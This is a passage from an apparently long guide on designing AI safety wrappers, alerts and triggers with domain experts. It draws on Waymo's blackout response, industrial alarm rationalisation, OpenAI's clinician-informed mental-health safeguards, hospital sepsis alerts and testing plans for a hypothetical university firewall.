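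Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The figure does not show how many assistants were working on the night of the blackout, or how many of them could take requests from San Francisco. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation.

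A shortage of people may not be the whole explanation. Waymo says an answer normally takes seconds. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 assistants could have handled them in 50 minutes. The assistants would also have had other cities to look after, and the requests came in a burst, but the calculation suggests that the way Waymo handled the queue mattered too.

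Smith suggests something similar in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but says it is speculation. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow far beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might have helped a car that had nowhere to go. A better system would have looked for the car at the front of the jam.

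The cars perhaps requested help too often for a fleet of this size. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked several self-driving companies about their remote assistants. Waymo replied that its cars request advice in ambiguous situations even when they can confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Unnecessary requests do almost no harm when a few dozen cars share a team of assistants with time to spare, but when hundreds of cars are in a blackout, each one lengthens the wait for a car that needs help.

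Waymo also told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough staff. These records are useful for planning an ordinary Saturday evening, but they are very little help in estimating how many requests will come in when a third of the city loses power.

The last problem was what a car did while it waited. Stopping is usually a sensible default for one confused car, because traffic can go around it, but hundreds of stopped cars can block the streets that an ambulance needs. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes a stricter rule at Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. If a remote assistant does not answer for any reason, the truck should remain safe and carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This would also help if the phone network failed, when even extra assistants could not reach the vehicles. The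 rule is harder to follow in a crowded city, where there may be nowhere to pull over.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's first remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This information comes from an outside source, like the electricity company's feed that the university could connect to its firewall, and it should prevent many requests with the same cause. But it also means the cars act with less human confirmation in a disaster. That tradeoff is reasonable if they handle dark intersections well. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although Waymo has not published how many needed help.

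SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more staff for the emergency hotline and introduced a form of triage. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. SFMTA asked the regulator to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and to consult the emergency services on the plans and test them jointly. A dispatcher could have told Waymo's engineers that a large power cut keeps ambulances and fire crews busier, so a blocked street does more harm than usual.

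*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars later ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the holiday. Remote advice cannot move a car with an empty battery, so the limit there is likely to be the number of retrieval crews. When storms flooded the city's streets on 18 November, several robotaxis again got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Acting before a queue forms is an improvement on the response to the blackout, although some cars still got stuck.

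### A trigger for the queue itself

Escalation can overload people, so the queue needs its own row in the trigger-response table. For the team of ten reviewers, the trigger could be the number of waiting cases. The team clears 300 cases an hour, or 25 in five minutes, so the queue must stay below 25 if nobody should wait more than five minutes. In the power cut, the backlog grows by five cases a minute and reaches 25 after five minutes, so a weekly staffing report would come much too late.

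The response should reduce new requests as well as speed up the answers. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its remote assistants are. When necessary, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. For the university's firewall, the equivalent might be to let the model propose new blocking rules only against addresses that are already doing damage.

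The group should allow for the time it takes to reduce service. In San Francisco, reports of trouble peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars stuck in traffic remain there after the company stops accepting passengers. The trigger therefore has to fire while the reviewers still seem to be coping. The company has to accept that this will interrupt service and lose fares on some days when nothing would have gone wrong.

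### Alarm rationalisation

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Once computers replaced panels of lamps, adding another alarm cost almost nothing, so engineers added thousands. Operators then had to pick out the few that mattered. The industry responded with alarm rationalisation, in which operators and engineers review the alarms together and justify each one. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, describe the process.

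Under these standards, an alarm is a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, the team writes down what could cause it, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. The team uses the answers to set the alarm's priority and threshold. An event that requires no action from the operator should not trigger an alarm, though the system can still log it.

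This forces both groups to explain themselves. An engineer who wants to add an alarm has to tell the operator what to do about it. An operator who wants to remove one has to satisfy the engineer that ignoring it is harmless, which offers some protection against people silencing an important alarm because they have grown used to it. For the university's firewall, the discussion might lead to these decisions:

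| Proposed alert | What the network manager would do | Time available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 percent of DNS requests go unanswered. | Remove the newest blocking rule. | 5 minutes | Keep it as a high-priority alarm. |
| The model's confidence falls below 0.9. | Nothing definite | Unclear | Log it for the engineer to review every week. |
| The disk that stores the logs is 80 percent full. | Order a larger disk. | 2 weeks | Send an email. |
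| A wireless access point goes offline. | Call an electrician if the whole building has lost power. | 30 minutes | Combine the alerts into one for each building. |

The standards also give target alarm rates for each operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and floods should take up less than about 1 percent of the time. A plant can meet these guidelines and still have badly chosen alarms.

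Two alarms in ten minutes is far below the 30 cases an hour that each reviewer handled in the queueing example, because a plant operator has to find out what is wrong and fix it, whereas a reviewer answers one prepared question and moves on. The network manager's job is closer to the operator's. If the firewall originally sent 240 alerts a day, they would average about 1.7 every ten minutes, which is near the upper target for somebody with no other duties. If 180 of them were low-confidence warnings, moving those to the log would leave one alert every 24 minutes.

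Even when the average number of alarms is manageable, a single problem can trigger many at once. If a power cut takes 200 access points offline, the manager could receive 200 alarms in a minute, and the one about unanswered DNS requests could be among them. Grouping the alarms by building might reduce them to four or five.

The same approach could have helped in San Francisco, where each car asked separately about the same power cut. An assistant could have confirmed once that the signals were out across a district and that cars there should treat them as four-way stops. A mistake in that answer would affect every car in the district, so it would be sensible for a second person to check it.

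## Does designing with domain experts make systems safer?

Designing with domain experts probably makes systems safer, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would have two teams build a wrapper for the same system, one team with operators and one without, and compare how much harm each wrapper let through. The available evidence comes from projects that involved experts and then measured some improvement. Other things also changed in those projects, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the experts.

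### The clinicians behind ChatGPT

The largest recent case is OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, which would mean about 1.35 million people a week if the share was the same.

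According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors supported OpenAI's work. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages. Others rated the replies of different models, or analysed them in more detail. OpenAI also wrote guides describing warning signs in a conversation and good and bad replies, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It used the guides to train and score the model.

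Clinicians then rated more than 1,800 replies, comparing the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October 2025 with older models. OpenAI also ran automated tests of the October version and the August version it replaced:

| Type of conversation | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Replies rated | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October versions |
|---|---|---|---|
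| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 507 | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the more credible of the two results, but they compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The two models differ in many ways that had nothing to do with the clinicians. OpenAI also reports only relative reductions, so a drop of 39 percent could mean that undesired replies fell from 10 to about 6 percent, or from 60 to about 37 percent.

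Whether the clinicians' 71 to 77 percent agreement is good depends on how many of the replies were undesirable. If half were, two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so 74 percent, the midpoint of the range, would be about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. If only a fifth were, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 68 percent of the time, so 74 percent would be only 6 points better than guessing.

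The automated tests come closer to isolating the effect of the October update, since both versions are GPT-5. However, an AI model did the grading, and according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This favours any new model. Suppose two models each fail in one conversation out of ten, independently. If a team tests them only on conversations where the first model failed, the first will score 0 percent and the second 90 percent.

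The same document allows a rough check on how much the clinicians mattered. It includes nine older tests on subjects unrelated to mental health, such as hate speech and personal data, and the October version did better on eight of them. Unacceptable replies fell by 44 percent for requests for self-harm instructions (from 19.5 to 11 percent) and by 58 percent for exploitative sexual content (from 21.5 to 9 percent). OpenAI may have worked separately on exploitative sexual content, but at least some of the improvement in self-harm replies could have come from better general training.

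The experts' authority was also limited. OpenAI says in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its expert council gives advice, but that OpenAI remains accountable for the decisions. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a clinician could stop a release.

### Routing and safety summaries

Most of this work changed the model itself, but OpenAI has also added several controls around it. One is routing, announced in September 2025. When software detects signs of acute distress, it passes the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The reasoning model spends longer working through the context before it replies. In the terms of the trigger-response table, the trigger is a sign of distress and the response is to switch algorithm.

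Some users of GPT-4o reacted strongly to being switched to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message and that the switch is temporary. This reduces disruption to ordinary conversations. But a person in crisis may follow an alarming message with one that looks harmless, so the router has to assess the second message in light of the first.

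OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a control for the harder version of this problem, in which the two messages come in separate conversations. A model trained for safety work writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about an earlier sign of danger. ChatGPT can use the note later, but only for a limited time and only when there is a serious safety concern.

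Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention, advised on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation might matter, and how long it should count. An engineer would struggle to work out how long from chat records, which rarely show what happened to the person afterwards. This is the clearest example in OpenAI's work of experts helping to set a wrapper's limits.

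In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of safe replies across several conversations rose by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases about harming others. Within one long conversation, it rose by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases about harming others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A 50 percent increase could take the share of safe replies from 60 to 90 percent, or from 40 to 60 percent, which would still leave many unsafe replies.

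The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

OpenAI did not test a version in which engineers alone chose these settings, so the results reflect the whole update, including new training. The experts' advice may account for a large or small part of them. OpenAI has also announced an escalation feature that lets adults name a trusted person to notify if they may need support (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

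### Is the app safer than the model?

Comparing a chatbot's public app with its API, the direct connection that software developers use, gives some idea of how much the controls outside the model achieve. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five companies' models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API. They counted how often the models answered directly instead of refusing or pointing to a crisis service.

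A direct answer can be appropriate when a question carries little risk. For questions that clinicians rated as very high risk, the models answered directly 24.8 percent of the time through the API but only 4.6 percent through the apps. For high-risk questions, the rates were 80.1 percent through the API and 48.4 percent through the apps. The apps may give the models different instructions as well as adding separate checks, but something outside the basic model clearly reduced direct answers.

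Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, reached a less encouraging result in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 imaginary users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 kinds of behaviour it measured. The apps showed banners with sources of help, but otherwise they were not generally safer than the API.

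The two studies measured different things. Cantor and colleagues asked blunt questions, whereas Transluce's imaginary users held longer conversations, and many represented borderline cases. Perhaps the apps' controls catch obviously dangerous questions well but add little when the danger emerges gradually. The models also changed between the two studies, which may explain some of the difference in results.

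Transluce found that recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. It tested the older models only through the API, so they may have behaved differently in an app. We can't tell from this improvement what clinicians contributed, because OpenAI's competitors can't be treated as a comparison group that worked without experts. Anthropic, for example, told Axios that experts had informed its training too.

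Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated a person's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a model may now urge someone to seek support while providing the harmful material in the same reply. A wrapper that checked only for a helpline number would let that reply through. A clinician who read a few such conversations could point out this gap before an engineer wrote the check.

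Access to experts does not guarantee that a trigger will work. OpenAI had a large network of doctors when it launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers led by a team at Mount Sinai in New York reported that ChatGPT Health's suicide-crisis alerts appeared inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves (Becker's Behavioral Health, *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*).

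### Sepsis Watch

Hospital alerts provide better evidence, because researchers can follow what happens to patients. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills about 270,000 Americans a year. It is treatable, but its early signs are easy to miss. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier automatic warnings at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina exhausted the staff with alarms and did not improve patients' outcomes.

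In 2016 Duke began again with a team of doctors, nurses, statisticians and engineers. They designed the way staff would use the warnings at the same time as the model, and called the result Sepsis Watch. Several of its features reflect what the clinicians knew about the hospital:

- The alerts go to rapid response nurses, who look after patients whose condition is getting worse anywhere in the hospital. The clinicians thought emergency department staff were too tired of alerts to be the right recipients.
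- The team set the threshold with a limit in mind of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. On an average day before launch, the system flagged only about 21 patients in total.
- The nurse telephones the emergency doctor about each flagged patient. Nobody goes on the treatment list until the doctor has reviewed the case and agreed.
- The first version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours. After trying it, the team replaced this with lists that keep every patient visible.

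Sepsis Watch ran silently for three months before launch. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold, and a committee of nurses, doctors and managers later had to approve every change. This gave its users more formal power than OpenAI appears to have given its clinicians.

Some problems appeared only when people used the system. The rapid response nurses at first called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The team found it better to call the bedside nurse directly. Leveson's worry about extra communication steps applies to hospitals as much as to software projects.

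In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the new system disrupted working relationships that people then had to repair. Rapid response nurses, who had previously had little contact with emergency doctors, were now phoning them about their patients. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week helping the two groups get used to working together.

Sepsis Watch also has an easy manual fallback. Duke added the system on top of normal care, so doctors could still diagnose sepsis in the usual way during the about 29 hours it was unavailable in the six-month pilot. The project took about 8,000 staff hours, or more than four years of one person's work, not counting students and trainees. That total covers the model and software as well as the joint design.

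### What changed at Duke

The main result is that a larger share of sepsis patients received the full treatment "bundle", a set of tests and drugs that the US government's Medicare programme recommends within three and six hours. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that Duke completed the bundle for an average of 28 percent of sepsis patients from 2016 until the launch, and for 63 percent in about the first six months afterwards. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* also says that completion of the three-hour bundle doubled.

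That is a large improvement, but there was no control group. The trial record, Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 patients in a single group. An average over nearly three years could also hide progress that had started before the launch. Sendak and colleagues report that 51 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours in the spring and summer of 2018, before Sepsis Watch existed. They used a different definition from the 28 percent figure, so the 51 and 63 percent figures are not directly comparable. Still, their result suggests that the size of the improvement depends a lot on how it is measured.

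The neural network may have played a fairly small part in the improvement. Of the 21 patients flagged on an average day, about 14 already met fixed criteria for sepsis, which an ordinary program could check. The other seven or so were flagged because the model predicted high risk. Nurses also used the system to follow up on unfinished treatment, and frontline staff received weekly figures on how often they completed the bundle. If these measures produced most of the improvement, it would be evidence for designing the work with clinicians but would provide little evidence about the AI.

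It is also unclear whether completing the bundle saves lives. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no moderate or strong evidence linking compliance to lower mortality. Sendak and colleagues did not report whether fewer patients died. Duke's result is therefore good evidence that staff used the system and changed their practice, but much weaker evidence that patients were safer.

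### Comparing Sepsis Watch with Epic

Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. In an outside test cited by *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were right. Its AUROC was 0.63, which means it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

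Duke's model did much better on data from other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 emergency visits to Summa Health, a community health system, and obtained an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 across four sites. Doctors and nurses helped to design the model, but their involvement may not explain this result.

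The second version of Epic's model casts doubt on that explanation. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, with the best results overlapping those of Sepsis Watch. Epic used a different type of model for the second version, and each health system adjusted it using data from its own past patients. The hospitals did not change how staff worked with the alerts, so better engineering closed much of the gap.

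Having experts on the team does not settle every design question, such as whether to give a sepsis model information about antibiotics. The first version used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the warning may come too late to help. This fault looks like one a doctor would have caught. Yet Duke's team, which included many doctors, deliberately gave its model information about antibiotics too, because including treatments had made the predictions more accurate.

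Wong and colleagues provide better evidence for involving local staff when a hospital sets up the alerts. Catching 60 percent of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. The analysis also excluded 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases because the patients developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model's developer considers its scores unreliable until one is. An outside engineer would probably need laboratory staff to explain how long a blood count takes on a busy night.

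Even the better model produces many false alarms. At the thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis. Another test, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted each prediction. Counting each prediction also gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses deal with each alert as it comes, so the lower AUROC may better reflect their experience of using the model.

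### A randomised trial of an alert

The strongest study of a clinical alert is a trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Cheney describes it in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*. The trial randomly selected which patients' sepsis alerts staff would see. For those patients, both the clinicians and the emergency department's pharmacists received the alert. Alerting pharmacists is useful because someone must prepare antibiotics before a patient can start them.

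Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that patients in the alert group had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. If the alert had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. Deaths and length of hospital stay did not differ significantly between the groups.

MetroHealth used Epic's first model for its alerts until it adopted the second in 2023. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Medical Xpress (2021) that other researchers had tested the score in isolation, not as a hospital would use it. The trial suggests he was right that a mediocre model can help if the right people receive its warnings.

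But the trial compared an alert with no visible alert, so it cannot show that including pharmacists mattered. A trial with a third group, in which only doctors saw the alert, could have measured that.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 sepsis patients, without random assignment, before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced a model that sends alerts to nurses. Hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17 percent, and completion of the treatment bundle rose by 5 points (Physician's Weekly gives both figures).

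The bundle is very unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 patients, five more received the full bundle and 1.9 fewer died, so the bundle would have had to save nearly two in five of the extra patients who received it. The alerts may have helped in other ways, such as by getting a doctor to the bedside sooner. But the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, and hospitals changed a great deal as the pandemic eased, which may also explain some of the fall.

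### Test pilots and grid operators

The benefit is easier to see in fighter aircraft. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the system that automatically rolls the plane and pulls it up to keep it from hitting the ground. The system compares the plane's path with a map of the terrain to determine when to start the manoeuvre.

Deciding when the system should take over was difficult because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. If it seized the controls during a normal low pass, it could endanger the mission, and pilots would probably switch it off. Engineers therefore worked with test pilots to find the point by which a pilot would already have pulled up, and set the system to act only after that. The margin between activating unnecessarily and activating too late to prevent a crash is small, because a plane descending at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres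 in half a second.

The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. Some had lost consciousness in a dive and would almost certainly have crashed without it. This is better evidence that a wrapper prevented deaths than any of the hospital studies provides, but it does not show how many pilots the system would have saved if engineers alone had chosen the intervention point.

The French electricity grid operator RTE has brought operators' needs into AI development by organising competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid running. In a 2021 edition, agents also had to warn a human operator in advance when they might be unable to cope, and indicate which part of the grid was at risk. Each agent had a limited budget for the operator's attention, so it could not do well by raising the alarm constantly.

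Those rules score an agent on two things an operator needs, early warning and few false alarms, and engineers can train the agent to improve that score. But the grid was simulated and no operator had to act on the warnings, so a high score does not show that people could have prevented a power cut. Waymo's cars might have benefited from a similar limit on alarms before the San Francisco blackout.

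### How strong is the evidence?

These cases answer two different questions. One is whether a safety system helped, and the other is whether domain experts made it better. The evidence on whether the systems helped can be ranked roughly as follows, with the strongest first:

| Case | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Unconscious pilots survived dives that would almost certainly have killed them. |
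| MetroHealth's sepsis alert | Random assignment makes other explanations unlikely, but the trial was small and found no clear effect on deaths. |
| San Diego's sepsis alert | Deaths fell, but other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. |
| Sepsis Watch | Staff completed more treatment, with no control group and an uncertain effect on survival. |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | The company tested its own product on conversations written to resemble real ones. |
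| Power-grid competitions | Nobody used the warnings. |

All six cases are weak evidence on whether domain experts made the difference, because none includes a version built without them. Duke comes closest to such a comparison, since the same hospital tried both approaches, and its earlier alerts failed while the ones designed jointly with experts did not. But the second attempt also had a new model, strong support from senior managers and thousands of hours of work.

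Research on hazard analysis does not establish whether designing with domain experts makes systems safer. In their tests of language models, Lee, Wu and their colleagues took the experts' answers as correct. Gallop's torpedo study compared ways of running a meeting among experienced people and did not include teams without experience.

A controlled comparison of hazard analyses would not be very expensive. Researchers could give every team the same firewall design, with 20 known hazards hidden in it. Half the teams would include a network manager, and the others would have an extra engineer instead to keep the teams the same size. Every team could use the same documents and language model. Judges who did not know which teams had a manager would count the hazards found. If the number found had a standard deviation of three across teams, and including a manager added three, about 17 teams in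 each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

It would be much harder to show that joint design prevents accidents. Suppose one decision in 1,000 causes harm and joint design halves that rate. Detecting the change with the same reliability would take about 47,000 independent decisions in each group. A busy firewall might make that many in an hour, but they wouldn't be independent, because they would all depend on one wrapper from one team, which might have been unusually good. Researchers would need to compare wrappers from many organisations, which would have to agree to have their operators randomly included in or left out of the design.

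## Who tests and revises the wrapper, and what do the rules require?

No trial has shown how much harm a jointly designed wrapper prevents, so each organisation has to test its own and keep checking it after launch. Operators and engineers both need to take part, because a wrapper that passes every technical test can still depend on a technician doing something that is impossible during a night shift.

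### Testing before launch

In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance with several allied agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and power stations. The agencies recommend testing in stages. Engineers start on equipment reserved for testing, where rough simulations allow quick changes, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and finally test in live operation. For the university's firewall, this might mean a simulation on the engineer's laptop, then a spare firewall connected to a few machines, then the campus network.

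The easiest test is a replay. The engineer feeds recorded traffic from past incidents through the model and the wrapper, and notes which triggers fire and how soon. The network manager writes down the right response to each incident before seeing the results. The group should keep a few incidents out of the design work, since a trigger based on last September's arrivals week will fire on that week's traffic. A replay also cannot show how traffic would change in response to the wrapper. If the wrapper had slowed the traffic on the day, computers would have repeated their DNS requests and added to the load, but the recording does not include those repeated requests.

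The group can then run the system silently on live data, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch for three months. The firewall records the rules it would have written but does not apply them, and technicians carry on as before. This shows how many alerts staff would receive in an ordinary week. It also gives better evidence about whether the alerts are right, because nobody acts on them. In live use, a warning that leads to treatment may prevent the event that would have confirmed it, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. However, a silent run from January to March does not include arrivals week, and it can't show what a wrong block would have done to users. The group should also agree in advance what to do if the silent system detects a real theft.

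Fault injection, in which the engineer deliberately breaks something, can test situations that did not arise during the silent run. The engineer might disconnect the electricity company's feed, delay the count of unanswered DNS requests by ten minutes, or crash the wrapper itself. The last test is especially important because the firewall might keep writing rules with nothing to check them. The network manager can suggest faults that have happened before.

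Engineers can also inject gradual changes into test data. Nirujan and colleagues describe Augur, a tool that alters the data in controlled ways and compares how well different statistical measures detect the change. KL divergence can give an early sign of change, while energy distance can give steadier evidence of a lasting decline over time. An engineer might therefore use KL divergence to decide when to start extra logging and energy distance to decide when to take the model out of service.

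In a drill, staff do the real work without the AI. Somebody turns off automatic blocking during a normal shift, and the technicians write rules by hand with only the tools and colleagues they would have in an outage. At least one drill should take place at night, and each should end with staff switching the AI back on, which they may never have practised. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses.

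Drills are better at finding problems than at proving a procedure reliable. Five successful drills in a row rule out, at 90 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 37 percent, because a procedure that fails 37 percent of the time would still pass all five about 10 percent of the time (0.63^5 ≈ 0.1).

### What counts as a pass

The group should write down the pass marks before testing, when nobody yet has a disappointing result to explain away. For the firewall, they might look like this:

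| Test | What the engineer judges | What the network manager judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whether each trigger fired, and how soon | Whether the response would have been right on the day | The wrapper holds every rule that would have blocked DNS replies. |
| Silent running | The number of alerts and any gaps in the data | Whether staff could have handled the alerts alongside their other work | No more than 60 alerts a day, at least half of them worth acting on |
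| Fault injection | Whether the wrapper noticed the fault and responded as agreed | Whether the screen made clear what had broken | The agreed response starts before the deadline for every fault. |
| Drill | Whether the switches, logs and backup tools worked | Whether staff did the work safely and in time | The night technician restores DNS within five minutes. |

Operators and engineers may disagree about the same result. According to Nirujan and colleagues, technical teams may judge a system by its overall statistics, while domain experts may ask whether an individual outcome crosses a threshold that matters in practice. Suppose the firewall and its wrapper get 9,990 of 10,000 replayed decisions right. The engineer sees an error rate of 0.1 percent, but the network manager finds that one of the ten mistakes would have cut off the emergency telephones. That mistake alone should make the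 system fail, because it broke a safety constraint. A pass should require both a low error rate and no broken constraints.

### Drift towards higher risk

A wrapper that passes its tests can still become less safe later. Dobbe reports that Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of system safety, concluded after decades of research that systems tend to become riskier over time. Safeguards are especially likely to weaken when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. Accident investigators often find that the accident was already likely before it happened.

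At the university, the head of IT might halve the number of night staff to save money. A technician who is tired of confirming each block every ten minutes might extend the limit to a day. The engineer might postpone a drill because everyone is busy. Each decision seems reasonable, and the network works as well as before.

Small changes can add up, though. Suppose an accident can happen only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails once in 100 times. The chance that all three fail together is one in a million. If each fails five times as often, that chance rises to (5/100)^3, or one in 8,000, which is 125 times as high.

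Dobbe's example of commercial pressure, the Boeing 737 MAX, comes from an industry known for its safety culture. In his account, Boeing was competing to update the 737 with new engines and bypassed certain checks on how they would affect the autopilot's behaviour. Two of the aircraft later crashed after nosedives that confused their pilots.

Accident investigations may make drift look more common than it is, because nobody investigates an organisation that cut costs and had no accident. But Rasmussen concluded that drift is predictable, so an organisation can look for early signs of it. At the university, these might include overdue drills, a growing list of exceptions, or alerts that staff take longer to answer each month.

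### Audits, investigations and reports

Dobbe describes several ways to notice drift before it causes harm, including audits, which check whether the safety constraints still hold in daily work and whether the design's assumptions are still true. Audits can mislead if people change their behaviour because they expect one, or if the auditors are not independent. Leveson recommends participatory audits, which do not punish anyone and cover every level of the organisation. The university's auditor would therefore ask the technician about the longer time limit and the head of IT about night staffing.

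Investigations of accidents and anomalies often stop at a single "root cause". If a technician mistypes an address and cuts off the library, recording "typing error" as the cause explains the incident but does not prevent the next one. The investigator should also find out why the control page accepted the address without a warning, and whether the technician was covering two jobs at the time.

A reporting system can catch problems even earlier, but only if people use it. Dobbe lists common reasons they don't: the system is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear someone will use the report against them. The university could address the lack of follow-up by telling everyone who files a report, within a week, what has changed or why nothing has.

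Fear of blame is harder to remove. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, most newspaper coverage focused on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to address their complacency. Punishing the driver would not have corrected these problems at Uber.

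Sidney Dekker describes a "just culture", in which the organisation keeps incident reviews separate from performance reviews, explains how it reaches its judgments and allows appeals. The reviewers include someone who understands the daily work. His advice on choosing reviewers also applies to design meetings.

People can still be held accountable. If a technician had sold an attacker access to the firewall, the university would need to hold a disciplinary hearing. Dekker's main concern is that the organisation is open about how it decides such cases. Technicians who make honest mistakes are more likely to report them if they know what will happen next.

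### Reviewing the triggers

Once a month, the network manager and the engineer could review these findings and revise the wrapper, looking for triggers that fired too often, that never fired, or that staff bypassed.

Triggers that fire too often can undermine the wrapper. Nirujan and colleagues cite research by Leest and others showing that repeated alerts requiring no action can lead teams to ignore or disable their monitoring. But an alarm can be correct even if nothing bad follows. If the wrapper holds a suspicious upload and the thief gives up, the log will contain an alarm but no theft. The security officer should examine a few such cases before anyone raises the threshold.

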